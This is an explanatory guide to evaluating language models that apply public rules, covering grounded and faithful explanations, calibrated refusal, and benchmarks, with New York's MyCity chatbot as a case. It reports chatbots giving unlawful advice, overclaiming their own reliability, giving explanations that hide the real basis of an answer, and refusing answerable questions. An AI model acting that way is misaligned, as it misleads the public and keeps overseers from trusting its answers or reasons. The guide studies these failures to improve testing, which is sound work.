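# How to test whether language models that apply public rules explain their answers correctly and decline when they should

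## What grounded explanation and calibrated refusal mean

Public bodies and companies use language models, programs that generate text after training on very large collections of writing, to answer questions about written rules. People ask them who qualifies for a benefit, what an employer owes its staff, or why an office turned down an application. An organisation can test such a system before the public uses it with an evaluation set, a collection of test questions with known acceptable responses. New York City's MyCity chatbot did badly on the two things that matter most to test, which are whether a system bases its explanations on the rules and facts that decide the matter and whether it declines to answer when it should.

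### The MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to answer questions about starting and running a business. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised owners trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) made the chatbot's errors public. Reporters at the non-profit newsroom had typed in questions that a landlord or restaurant owner might ask. When they asked whether buildings had to accept tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, the bot answered no. But New York landlords may not reject tenants because of where their income comes from, unless the building is small and the landlord or a relative lives there. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a reprint on the website HackerNoon, describes similar errors.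 The bot said that a restaurant could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law prohibits, and that an employer could take workers' tips.

The answers also varied between attempts. One reporter got the correct answer about vouchers, but when ten staff members separately asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one. A tester who asked only once could have passed the bot on a question it usually got wrong.

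Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *New York City’s AI chatbot*, that the city left the bot online. The city put a stronger warning on the page, telling users not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. When reporters for The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) then asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it replied that they could.

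The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) documents a second problem with the bot. The technology office had reviewed 48 user questions that the bot should have answered and found that it gave no answer to 23. When the auditors asked about business trash disposal, the bot replied that it had no information, but when they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The 48 questions came from one of the office's own reports, and users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, so 23 in 48 is not an estimate of how often the bot failed overall. The auditors' repeated question is stronger evidence of a problem, because the bot first declined and then answered the same question.

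A member of new mayor Zohran Mamdani's transition team had seen the press reports and proposed cutting the chatbot to help close a budget gap, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), and by 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) lists several AI tools that city agencies still use. The app for 311, the city's line for non-emergency services, now has an AI-enabled search, which a frustrated user describes in Donnelly (2026), *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*. In October 2026 the city also proposed a rule for private companies' customer service bots. The rule would require companies to offer customers a person to talk to and to keep their systems from giving irrelevant or incorrect information, according to Sundaram (2026), *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service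 chatbots*.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) treats MyCity as a case of an agency that trusted a model's general competence and did too little testing on local rules. The evidence on this is limited. The technology office told the auditors that it did test the bot, but its one-page summary of a 2023 test had too little detail for them to judge whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers. Whatever testing the office did, reporters still found errors on the site by asking plain questions.

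### Where language models apply written rules

MyCity was a governance application, meaning one that uses a language model to answer, explain, check or decide something under written public or organisational rules. It belonged to the most visible group of these applications, public information, as does the British government's GOV.UK Chat. In this group, a person asks what the rules are, reads the reply alone, and usually cannot tell if it is wrong.

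When a model supports caseworkers, an official stands between it and the public. The model finds the relevant rule or drafts a note, and the official can catch mistakes if they have time to check and have not stopped checking after a long run of good drafts.

Explaining denials takes more care, because there is often a legal duty to give reasons. Rystrøm and colleagues note that administrative law in most democracies requires authorities to give reasons for consequential decisions to the people affected. A person who receives the wrong reason may contest the wrong point on appeal. Finally, a compliance check compares conduct or a document with written policy. For example, it might test whether an employer's handling of tips follows labour law. If the check wrongly finds no violation, the error can go unnoticed until an inspection.

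### An invented heating grant

A small invented scheme makes it easier to see what a good explanation and a good refusal require. Suppose that a council pays a heating grant under four rules:

- **R1.** The applicant's income is below £20,000.
- **R2.** The applicant's savings are below £6,000 (£5,000 before 1 April 2026).
- **R3.** The applicant has lived in the area for twelve months.
- **R4.** An officer may waive R3 in exceptional circumstances.

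Ada, who is also invented, has an income of £21,000, savings of £7,500 and 14 months' residence. R1 and R2 would each rule her out on its own. Her savings also exceed the older limit, so the date of her application makes no difference. She meets R3, so she doesn't need the waiver in R4.

Ada's application can serve as a case, the basic item of an evaluation set. A case consists of a question, the facts about a person or event, and the rules the system may use. Each case has a reference answer, which is the response or set of responses that those rules and facts support. The reference answer for Ada's case is that she does not qualify, both because of her income and because of her savings.

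### True, grounded, faithful, useful

An explanation of Ada's denial is grounded if the applicable rules and the facts of her case support every claim in it. Suppose the reply to Ada correctly adds that the council also runs a fuel voucher scheme. That claim is true but not grounded, because nothing in R1 to R4 or in her file supports it.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives a medical example of the same failure. The system receives a passage on the side effects of aspirin and writes an answer containing four claims. The passage supports three. The fourth, that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients, is correct but appears nowhere in the passage, so the answer scores 75%. Marking down a true claim is reasonable because the reader cannot check it against the source, and a model that fills gaps from its training will sometimes fill them with something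 false.

An explanation can also be grounded but false. If a clerk records an applicant's income as £21,000 instead of £12,000, the explanation that the applicant is over the R1 limit is grounded in the file but false. Commey makes the same point about incorrect sources. An explanation based on an out-of-date rule, however, is not grounded, because the definition above requires the *applicable* rules. For example, a reply that applies the £5,000 savings limit to a May 2026 applicant is not grounded, even if it matches an old guidance page word for word.

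A faithful explanation states what actually produced the system's answer. Suppose the system turned Ada down because it applied R3 as if the rule required 24 months' residence. If its explanation cites her 14 months, the explanation is faithful, though neither true nor grounded. If it cites her income and savings instead, the explanation is true and grounded, and a reviewer who compares it with the rules will pass it. But it would not reveal the system's error, and the system will wrongly turn down the next applicant with 14 months' residence, a low income and no savings.

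This is a concern with language models because the same program produces both the answer and, on request, fluent reasons for it. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that those reasons reflect the basis of the decision. To measure this gap, *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) scores explanations separately for plausibility (how reasonable and stable they look beside an expert's) and for faithfulness. In one example, an explanation by the model Gemma 7B about transplanting kidneys from elderly donors scores 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness. Both scores are composites that the researchers designed themselves, so the exact difference between them means little. *LExT* also warns, citing earlier work and without testing the claim, that a convincing but unreliable explanation can be more dangerous than none.

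The word "faithfulness" causes confusion. Many systems retrieve documents and then write an answer from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In RAGAS, a framework for scoring such systems that Commey describes, faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. This score measures grounding and doesn't show what produced the answer. A supplier that advertises 95% faithfulness therefore needs to explain whether the figure measures grounding or how accurately the explanations describe what produced the answers.

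Usefulness depends on the reader. A letter telling Ada only that she does not meet the scheme's criteria could be true, grounded and faithful, yet teach her nothing. If the letter named only R1, she might cut her hours to get under £20,000, apply again, and be denied because of her savings. Such a letter lacks recourse validity, the property that some change to the facts an explanation cites, with the request unchanged, would reverse the denial. The remark about fuel vouchers is ungrounded, but it might be the most useful sentence to her. A caseworker would probably prefer the rule number and the figure.

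Grounding is the easiest of these properties to test, since a tester needs only the rules and the file. To check truth, the tester needs evidence from outside the file, such as payslips. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the system. Commey observes that usefulness is subjective enough that people usually have to judge it.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge or authority

Much of the research on refusal concerns harmful requests, which a model should decline even if it could answer them well. In governance applications, the question is usually whether the system has enough information to answer and the authority to do so. TAIRC's *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* (2026), a guide to evaluating refusals in public institutions, uses "refusal" only for harmful requests. It uses "epistemic abstention" for cases where evidence is missing or unreliable, and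 "institutional deferral" for cases where a human official retains the authority to decide. It argues that using a single label for all three hides why the system stopped.

That warning is sound, but papers use different terms, and many use "abstention" for the whole field. Here a refusal is any response that withholds a direct answer because the system lacks knowledge or authority. It can be a plain "I cannot tell", a request for a missing fact, or a referral to an official. If an applicant to the heating grant leaves the savings box empty and passes the other rules, the system lacks knowledge and should ask for the figure. If an applicant has lived in the area for eight months and cites a family emergency, more facts will not help, because R4 gives that decision to an officer.

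New York's childcare portal, another part of MyCity, led to a dispute over the limits of a system's authority. The NYC Comptroller's auditors wanted the portal to check children's ages and household income, since 46% of the 140,760 applications submitted through it had turned out to be ineligible. The technology office objected that state rules make the social services district "solely responsible" for determining eligibility, and that there are exceptions for special needs and homelessness. The auditors answered that the rules do not forbid warning applicants that they may be over a limit. The auditors' reading seems the better one, and it allows a system without authority to decide eligibility to tell people what the rule says and how their figures compare with it.

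Graders who confuse the two kinds of refusal will mark down good answers. If a landlord asks whether he may lock out a tenant, a filter for harmful requests might block the question because lockouts are often illegal. But the rules do answer it. In New York, a landlord may not lock out someone who has lived there for 30 days, and telling the landlord this helps protect the tenant.

### Calibration, and why the refusal rate misleads

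A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model that gives a confidence level with each answer is well calibrated if its answers are right about as often as those levels imply. Commey notes that calibration lets an organisation send low-confidence answers to a person for review.

Calibrated refusal means refusing when the chance of error is too high for the harm an error would do, and answering otherwise. A one-in-ten chance of error is tolerable when a model states a library's opening hours, but not when it tells a tenant that she has no right to stay in her home. The model's confidence alone therefore can't determine when it should refuse. People at the institution should decide how serious each kind of mistake is before the test begins, because the acceptable chance of error depends on it.

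A raw refusal rate, the share of questions that a system declines, does not measure any of this. Suppose the rules and facts settle 70 of 100 invented cases and leave 30 open. Two systems each refuse 30 cases, so both have a refusal rate of 30%. The first refuses exactly the 30 open cases, while the second refuses 30 cases picked at random. On average, the second system will refuse only 9 of the open cases and give direct answers to the other 21. Those are unsupported answers, meaning direct answers in cases that the available rules and facts do not settle. It will also refuse 21 of the settled cases, and those are needless refusals.

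A higher refusal rate does not make a system safer. TAIRC cites OR-Bench, a 2024 test of 25 models, in which models that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.878. That figure does not apply to benefit rules, because the prompts concern harmful requests and the models are old. The same pattern plausibly holds there, though, since the easiest way to avoid wrong answers is to give fewer answers of any kind. After the first press reports, New York appeared to narrow the range of questions MyCity would answer, and the audit later found that it declined questions about cash assistance and business licences that it should have answered.

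The choice of denominator can also hide the problem. The technology office claimed that the bot was more than 95% accurate. According to the NYC Comptroller, the office had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded, and dividing by the number of questions people asked would have given between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025.

TAIRC accepts that an institution may rationally tolerate more needless refusals where a wrong answer would do severe harm. The effect of a refusal also depends heavily on what happens next. If a clerk picks up the question within minutes, the applicant has lost very little. When MyCity refused questions about city government, its standard reply was that its knowledge was limited to city government topics. Users had to work out for themselves that slightly rewording the question might get an answer.

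## Deciding which rules, facts and responses the test covers

When MyCity's auditors faulted the bot for declining a question, they relied on a view of what it should have answered. A tester does better to set out the expected behaviour in a written specification before writing any cases. The specification covers who uses the system, which rules count, whether the system may draw on anything else, and which responses are acceptable. A tester who decides these points case by case, after seeing the system's answers, may be tempted to favour the system.

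### Writing the specification

The right response can depend on who the user is as well as on the facts. If the heating grant applicant with eight months' residence and a family emergency asks the question herself, the system should tell her that she does not meet R3, that an officer may waive it, and how to ask for a waiver. If the user is the officer who holds that power, the system should set out R4 and the relevant facts and leave the decision to the officer, because a referral would be useless.

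The specification also identifies the rule corpus, the dated set of laws, regulations and guidance that the test treats as authoritative. An applicant with savings of £5,500 who applied on 20 March 2026 might ask in May why the council turned him down. The current limit is £6,000, but the limit that applied to him was £5,000, so the corpus has to keep the old figure and the dates when it was in force. The eCFR, the US government's website for federal regulations, changes continuously and is not an official legal edition. A tester who copies a real rule from it should record the date to which the copy was current. For example, its copy of the food assistance rule on notices, *Notice of adverse action*, was current to 12 August 2026.

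Allowing the system to use knowledge from outside the corpus can reverse a reference answer. Ben, another invented applicant, earns £18,000, receives £4,000 a year in disability payments, and meets R2 and R3. R1 sets an income limit but does not define income. Suppose the council has a separate guidance page that excludes disability payments from income.

If the specification allows only the supplied rules, R1 to R4 do not settle Ben's case, since his income could be £18,000 or £22,000. The reference answer is to tell him that the outcome depends on whether disability payments count and to refer him to the council. If the specification allows any true source, the guidance settles the case and the reference answer is that he qualifies. A system that tells Ben he qualifies therefore gives an unsupported answer under the first specification, and one that refers him to the council refuses needlessly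 under the second.

A test that allows only the supplied rules is easier to grade, because the grader can check each claim against a fixed set of texts. But a public service that sent Ben away when the answer was on the council's website would serve him badly, even if its system scored highly on the test. The council could fix this by adding the guidance page to the corpus and still barring all other sources. If the tester does allow any true source, the system should name its source and the date, since the model might be recalling another council's guidance. The specification should also record which gaps in the rules are deliberate, so that nobody later mistakes them for accidental omissions of needed rules.

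The last part of the specification lists the responses that count. For the applicant who left the savings box empty but passes the other rules, the system could respond in at least five ways:

- It tells her that she qualifies, which is an unsupported answer.
- It gives a conditional answer, that she qualifies if her savings are below £6,000.
- It asks how much she has in savings.
- It refers her to the grants office.
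- It replies that it cannot tell.

The conditional answer is probably the best of these in a letter, because she knows her savings and can work out the rest. In a chat window, asking about her savings works just as well. The referral takes up her time and the office's over a figure she could have typed in, and the bare "cannot tell" gives her no next step. All but the conditional answer count as refusals, but the specification can still give them different marks. It should also include the institution's ranking of errors by seriousness.

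### What the law requires of an explanation

Any legal duty the organisation has to explain its decisions also belongs in the specification. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes about them without human involvement, if the effects are legal or similarly significant.

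The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, although the profiling had rated her as not creditworthy.

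The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", concise and clear enough for her to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. They suggested that a court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the real profiling had produced a different result from the one the company reported, the company had to explain the difference. A company that claims a trade secret still has a duty to explain, and must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

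Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that an official signs after relying on a high-risk AI system, such as one that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

It is less clear when people can start to use this right. The original date was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, with effect from 27 July according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2027 as the new date for duties on high-risk systems of this sort. But *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, applies the delay to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article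 86 is in Chapter IX. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the delayed part, so a council could argue that it does not have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation until 2 December 2027. Anyone writing a specification now should probably include the duty, because the test may still be in use by then.

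The rule for SNAP, the main US food assistance programme, is much more specific. Before a state agency cuts or ends a household's benefits during the approved period, it must usually send a notice. The notice must state the planned action, the reason for it, the household's right to a hearing, a telephone number, and whether benefits can continue until the hearing is decided. It must also warn the household that it may have to repay those continued benefits if it loses the hearing, and mention free legal help if any is available. States can add to this list. *Notice of Adverse Action*, from the manual of Montana's health department (DPHHS), also requires the notice to cite the specific state and federal regulations behind the action.

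A tester can turn much of this into checks on a response, though some duties depend on facts that no response contains.

| Duty | What a case can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: identify the personal data used | Ada's explanation names her income and savings | Whether the system also used something it did not mention |
| GDPR: explain the procedure actually applied | Little from the text alone; reruns with altered facts give some evidence | What produced the original decision |
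| GDPR: say how different data would change the result (one way to comply) | The stated change does reverse the result on a rerun | Whether Ada could make that change |
| AI Act: explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role | The explanation names the deciding rules and facts | How far the official relied on the system |
| SNAP: include the listed items | Each item is present and correct | Whether anyone answers the telephone |
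| SNAP: use easily understandable language | Sentence length and unexplained terms | Whether recipients understand it, which only readers can show |
| SNAP: allow at least ten days' notice | The dates in the draft are consistent | When the agency posted it |

The duty to explain the procedure actually applied requires explanations to be faithful, and the Austrian case shows how hard it is for an outsider to check whether they are. The Vienna court's expert thought the woman would need the formula, her own values and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. A tester with access to the system can check more easily by changing one fact and running the case again.

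The test should also cover when each duty applies. The SNAP notice rule covers cuts and terminations, not the denial of a first application, so a test that marks down a first denial for not mentioning continued benefits applies the wrong rule. The rule also has exemptions, for example when the agency has reliable information that everyone in the household has died. A system that drafts notices should recognise such a case and not draft one.

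The reason a notice gives has to be one that the law allows, which is harder to check than whether the notice gives a reason at all. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built an automated check for this using CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. They had a language model translate the eligibility rules into logical constraints. A solver, a program that looks for contradictions, then tested explanations from 50 appealed cases against those constraints. An explanation that fails does not justify the decision, but the decision may still be right, since an ineligible household can receive a letter that gives the wrong reason. Because every household in the sample had appealed, the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary notices fail.

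### Rules that no response can break

Suppose the council's procedure manual requires staff to keep application files for six years and to decide each application within 28 days. No reply to an applicant can comply with or break either rule. Someone has to check the council's files and dates to find out whether it complies.

In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) measured how common such rules are. They extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 public documents, including financial conduct rules, laws on AI transparency, and the specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their own models. Three language models from different companies then judged whether an AI assistant could comply with or break each obligation in a single response or tool call (an instruction to other software). At least two of the three judged that it could for 489 obligations (48.8%). Rhodes and Singer withheld 88 of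 these because testing them would have meant asking for content that AI providers prohibit, and tested 397 of the remaining 401.

The share that passed the screen was 68.0% for the AI companies' specifications, 32.3% for transparency laws, 25.4% for conduct regulation and 16.0% for analytical guidance. Rhodes and Singer's explanation is that regulation binds firms even when it concerns what a machine tells a person. Article 50 of the AI Act, for instance, requires providers to design AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with one. A notice on the page might satisfy that duty, so a model's response may not show whether the provider has complied. Rhodes and Singer had predicted that 60–90% of the obligations in Article 50 would pass, but 39.3% did.

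The screen was least reliable on public rules. One expert reviewed 60 obligations without knowing which ones the models had kept. The expert agreed that 17 of the 18 kept obligations from AI companies' specifications bind an AI system, but agreed on only 6 of the 12 from the other documents. Twelve items is a very small sample, but the result is still a reason to have a person check any selection of public rules that a model makes.

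To test explanations, a benefits office also needs to ask a broader question than Rhodes and Singer did: whether a response could get a rule *wrong*. They asked whether a response could *break* a rule, which suits duties on the system itself, such as telling people about their right to a hearing. But R1 places no duty on the assistant, and the assistant can still misapply it. It can also tell an applicant that the council destroys files after two years when the manual requires six. Far more of a benefit scheme's rules would qualify for testing under the broader question, so Rhodes and Singer's percentages are not a reason to avoid testing them.

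Their expert found the rule extracted from the legal text faithful to its source in 53 of 56 items, but noted that several had lost a qualifying clause. If a test rule loses an exception this way, a system that correctly applies the exception will look non-compliant. In the heating grant example, this would happen if R3 were copied into the test without R4. The reference answer for the applicant with eight months' residence and a family emergency would be a flat denial, and the grader would mark down a system that told her about the waiver.

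Rhodes and Singer also designed a measure of whether a system still follows a rule when a tester rewords the question without changing its meaning. Typing "nyc" exposed MyCity's sensitivity to wording. They did not run this measure, so *BMMS* has no results on rewording. They did run four versions of each test under rising pressure: a direct request, a request inside a scenario, a borderline case, and an adversarial attempt to make the model break the rule. From the first version to the last, the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell by 0.213 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. The scores of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 barely changed. But steady averages can hide failures on individual rules, and even Haiku complied at all four levels on only 59.2% of the rules.

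Rhodes and Singer leave out any test that the model declines, so a model can raise its score by refusing. This made little difference in their data, since the models they compared declined less than 5% of the tests based on OpenAI's specification. In a benefits test with many cases that call for a refusal, the same scoring would fail to measure whether models decline when they should, which is half the test's purpose. Pooling scores from different documents could also mislead, and Rhodes and Singer avoid this by reporting them separately. GPT-4o scored 0.708 on the AI companies' specifications and 0.461 on the transparency laws. The specifications supplied 295 of the 397 rules, so a single average would have hidden the weaker result.

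### Obeying a workflow and complying with the law

A response can break a rule in the test without breaking any law. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (language models that can operate other software) on 120 customer service tasks in six regulated fields, and scored outcome and process separately. For example, when a customer disputes a bank charge, the agent passes on outcome if it files the right dispute, and on process if it also gives the required notices and takes the steps in the required order.

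Seven models attempted every task, for a total of 840 runs. They reached the right outcome in 69.3% of runs but passed both checks in only 13.8%. In government benefits, the figures were 84.3% and 4.3%. A test that checked only whether the claim was submitted correctly would have missed most of the failures.

Yu and colleagues warn that a failed process check does not necessarily mean the agent broke the law, because some of their requirements come from institutions' procedures. In the insurance tasks, for example, the agent had to read the policy summary before checking whether the person reporting a claim had the authority to do so. That order comes from an institution's workflow, and the cited regulations do not explicitly require it. Agents broke this requirement in 47 of the 466 runs that had the right outcome but the wrong process. Dropping it raised the model Qwen3.6-Plus's full passes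 from 18 to 24.

Other requirements came from the benchmark's own design. By default, an agent could only draft a form, and the surrounding software submitted it once the customer had confirmed the details. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 submit forms itself, the share of its runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Most of the drop came from penalties for submitting forms, even though the agent was now allowed to do so. When the researchers removed the checks on how it submitted forms, the share was 18.3%.

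A requirement with a clear legal source can still change when researchers turn it into a test. Under a US banking rule, Regulation E, a bank that wants written confirmation of an error reported by phone must tell the customer so during the call and give an address. Yu and colleagues check that the agent did this before asking the customer to confirm the draft. That deadline is sensible, but they chose it themselves and it isn't in the regulation. Senior software engineers reviewed the researchers' translation of the rules, but the project had no independent legal validation. An agent could also pass every check and still break a duty that the researchers had not included.

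Yu and colleagues record each requirement on a "rule card", which gives the source, when the requirement applies, what the agent must do, and what evidence in the transcript would show that the agent did it. Testers of governance applications could copy this format and add whether the requirement comes from law, official guidance, the institution's own procedure or the tester's design. They could then report a separate failure rate for each origin. For example, if the council's manual tells staff to check residence before income, a system that checks Ada's income first has failed to follow the manual. The council may want to know about that failure, but the failure gives Ada no reason to appeal.

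## Writing the cases and their reference answers

Once the tester has a specification, they need to write cases, each with a reference answer they can defend. A language model can write questions and answers from official text, experts can list what a good response must contain, or a programmer can turn the rules into a program that computes the answer.

| Method | Cost | Realism | Precision | Typical errors |
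|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation from official text | Low per case | Fair: the wording can imitate real questions, but a page supplies the answer to each one | Uneven, because people check only a sample | Questions that lack a necessary fact; garbled reference answers |
| Expert rubrics | High per case | High, if the experts start from real enquiries | Good on substance, but someone must judge whether a response meets each point | Few cases on rare problems; points that need unpublished information |
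| Executable rules | High at first, then almost nothing per case | Low: the facts arrive complete | Exact, for rules that a program can express | The same coding mistake in every case; no room for discretion |

### Generating questions from official text

CitizenQuery-UK is a set of 22,066 question-and-answer pairs about British government services. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (*The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, 2026) built it from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the government's website. They gave the text to Qwen 2.5 72B, a language model from Alibaba, and prompted it to invent a persona (an age group, education, region, income level and so on), write a question that this person might ask, and answer it from the page alone. To make the questions sound less machine-written, they modelled the phrasing on posts from Reddit and other forums.

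Three people then twice reviewed the same 100 pairs, less than half a percent of the set. Even if a random sample of 100 contained no errors, up to about 3% of the whole set, or some 650 pairs, could still be faulty. One of the paper's own examples shows the kind of error that can remain. An employer who can't afford to pay an employee's tax refund asks how to get help from the tax office, and the persona's age is under 18. The reference answer gives a typical wait of three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" if the employer supplies bank details. A grader would struggle to decide what counts as a correct response.

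To score a response, Majithia and colleagues have a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, split both the reference answer and the response into single claims. The same model then judges whether the reference answer supports each claim in the response. If the reference answer contains K facts and the response makes N claims, of which S have support, then:

- precision = S / N
- recall = S / K, or 1 if that is smaller
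- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a reference answer has four facts, and a response makes six claims, three of them supported. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75, and F1@K is 0.6.

The measure compares the response with the reference answer rather than the whole gov.uk page. Majithia and colleagues chose this because the pages are full of conditions ("if you are under 18...") that a weak grader could misread. As a result, a correct claim from the same page counts against the response if the reference answer omits it.

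The formula can also fail to penalise repetition as intended, because S counts claims in the response rather than facts in the reference answer. A response that stated one correct fact four times would get full marks against a four-fact reference answer unless the splitting step removed the duplicates.

These results are for the 11 models, without example answers in the prompt. The four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500 questions, and the other seven answered 7,355.

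| Model | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Refusal rate | Average extra claims (N − K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.38% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.16% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (also the grader) | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.71% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.00% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.80% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.20% | 14.2 |
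| ChatGPT o3 | 0.810 | 0.960 | 0.20% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.797 | 0.933 | 0.22% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.787 | 0.938 | 0.60% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.40% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.37% | 5.7 |

Each model's median is above its mean, so the typical response was good and a minority were very bad. ChatGPT 5.2 and o3 have the two highest medians but only middling means.

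The researchers also ran the test with three example answers in the prompt. Five models then made fewer claims and became less accurate, another five became more accurate, and o3 made more claims but became less accurate. The Open Data Institute, the London research organisation where Majithia works, reports the first result as if it applied to the models in general.

### Why low refusal is weak evidence here

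The Open Data Institute's test questions were all supposed to have answers. The prompt told Qwen to ask only about "definite information", and the researchers later adjusted their prompts so that reference answers would not send people elsewhere unnecessarily. Even a system that knew gov.uk perfectly would refuse almost none of these questions, so the refusal rates alone don't support the Institute's conclusion that "AI is not brave enough to say 'I don't know'".

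The rates are also close to the measurement error. The program that detects refusals wrongly flagged about one in 150 valid answers (0.67%), and only Kimi K2's rate was clearly higher than that.

The institute's complaint has some merit, though. The models received the question and the persona but not the page, so a model that didn't know a rule should have admitted it. Instead, Llama 3.1 8B stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate requires a court order, which the institute lists as an error. The low scores are therefore better evidence of overconfidence than the low refusal rates, but some of the low scores may come from faulty reference answers. A test of overconfidence would need questions that gov.uk leaves open, or a record of how sure each model was.

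Some of the questions may accidentally leave out facts needed to answer them, even though the model that wrote them was told to write only answerable questions. In another of the institute's examples, Qwen3 32B told a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines which return is due and when. If the question didn't state the legal form, Qwen3 32B should have asked for it, and a reference answer with a definite deadline would be wrong.

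Models that generate test questions also tend to leave out the kinds that cause the most trouble. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that in the British government's first trial of a chatbot for gov.uk, the chatbot made things up mostly in response to "ambiguous or inappropriate queries". A model that writes questions from a clear official page is unlikely to produce queries of either kind.

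### High scores and many extra claims

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest mean score and also the most extra claims, which is odd for a measure meant to penalize extra claims. The paper gives the average length of a reference answer, 499 characters, but not the average number of facts. If that number were 10, or about eight words a fact, Haiku's average response would make 26.6 claims. If the response covered each of the 10 facts exactly once and its other claims were unsupported, precision would be 10/26.6, or 0.38, and F1@K would be 0.55.

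A score of 0.87 with full recall requires a precision of about 0.77, which means the grader found support for roughly 21 claims in a reference answer with 10 facts.

A different assumption about K does not make the figure plausible. If each fact could support only one claim, the best possible F1@K would be 2K / (2K + 16.6). For that to equal 0.87, the average reference answer would need about 57 facts of nine characters each. The averages may include a few very long responses, which might account for part of the discrepancy but probably not most.

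So either the grader was lenient or many of the claims were repeats. Majithia and colleagues describe Haiku's longest responses as full of tables and "repeated or loosely related information", and the formula gives repeated claims full credit. They also sampled 100 outputs from the scoring process and found only minor differences between the grader's judgments and people's. Leniency is possible, but repetition could explain much of the result. Someone could settle this in an afternoon by reading thirty of the longest responses and marking each claim as new and supported, repeated, or unsupported.

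Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the grader only has to check a letter, but people who write to a council don't supply a list of possible answers. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which draws on 687 documents of British public health guidance, includes both multiple-choice and free-form questions.

### Expert rubrics

Content designers wrote ideal questions and answers for the government's early chatbot trials, and specialists marked the responses by hand, according to a reply by GOV.UK's lead data scientist, Matthew Gregory, under *Experimenting with how generative AI could help GOV.UK users* (2024). Hand marking gets expensive when there are many models to test. Experts can instead write a rubric once, listing the points that a good response should make, and leave the marking to other people or software.

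*Public Benefits Bench* uses this method for SNAP. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, wrote its 459 questions, which cover all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. SNAP policy experts validated the 2,931 criteria used to grade the answers. A model's score is the share of criteria it meets, and the published scores are based on a random sample of 230 questions.

Each question has an opening query and some background. For example, someone might ask whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP eligibility in Indiana, and reveal the size of the bonus only later in the conversation. A second model, GPT-5.5, plays the client, and a third, Claude Opus 4.7, grades the conversation. Vals AI ran its June 2026 study under four conditions, with these average scores:

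| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation alone added 24.5 points, compared with 4.5 for web search alone. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, scored lower with web search than without it. Vals AI explains the large gain from conversation by noting that caseworkers also get SNAP decisions right through a good interview. Eligibility depends on facts about the household, and a model that has to reply at once must guess them or try to cover every possibility.

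A case therefore needs a rule for what happens after the first reply. In the heating grant example, the background notes could list £4,200 in savings for the applicant who left the savings box empty, and the simulated applicant would give that figure only if the system asked. A single-reply version of the case would instead test whether the system notices the gap.

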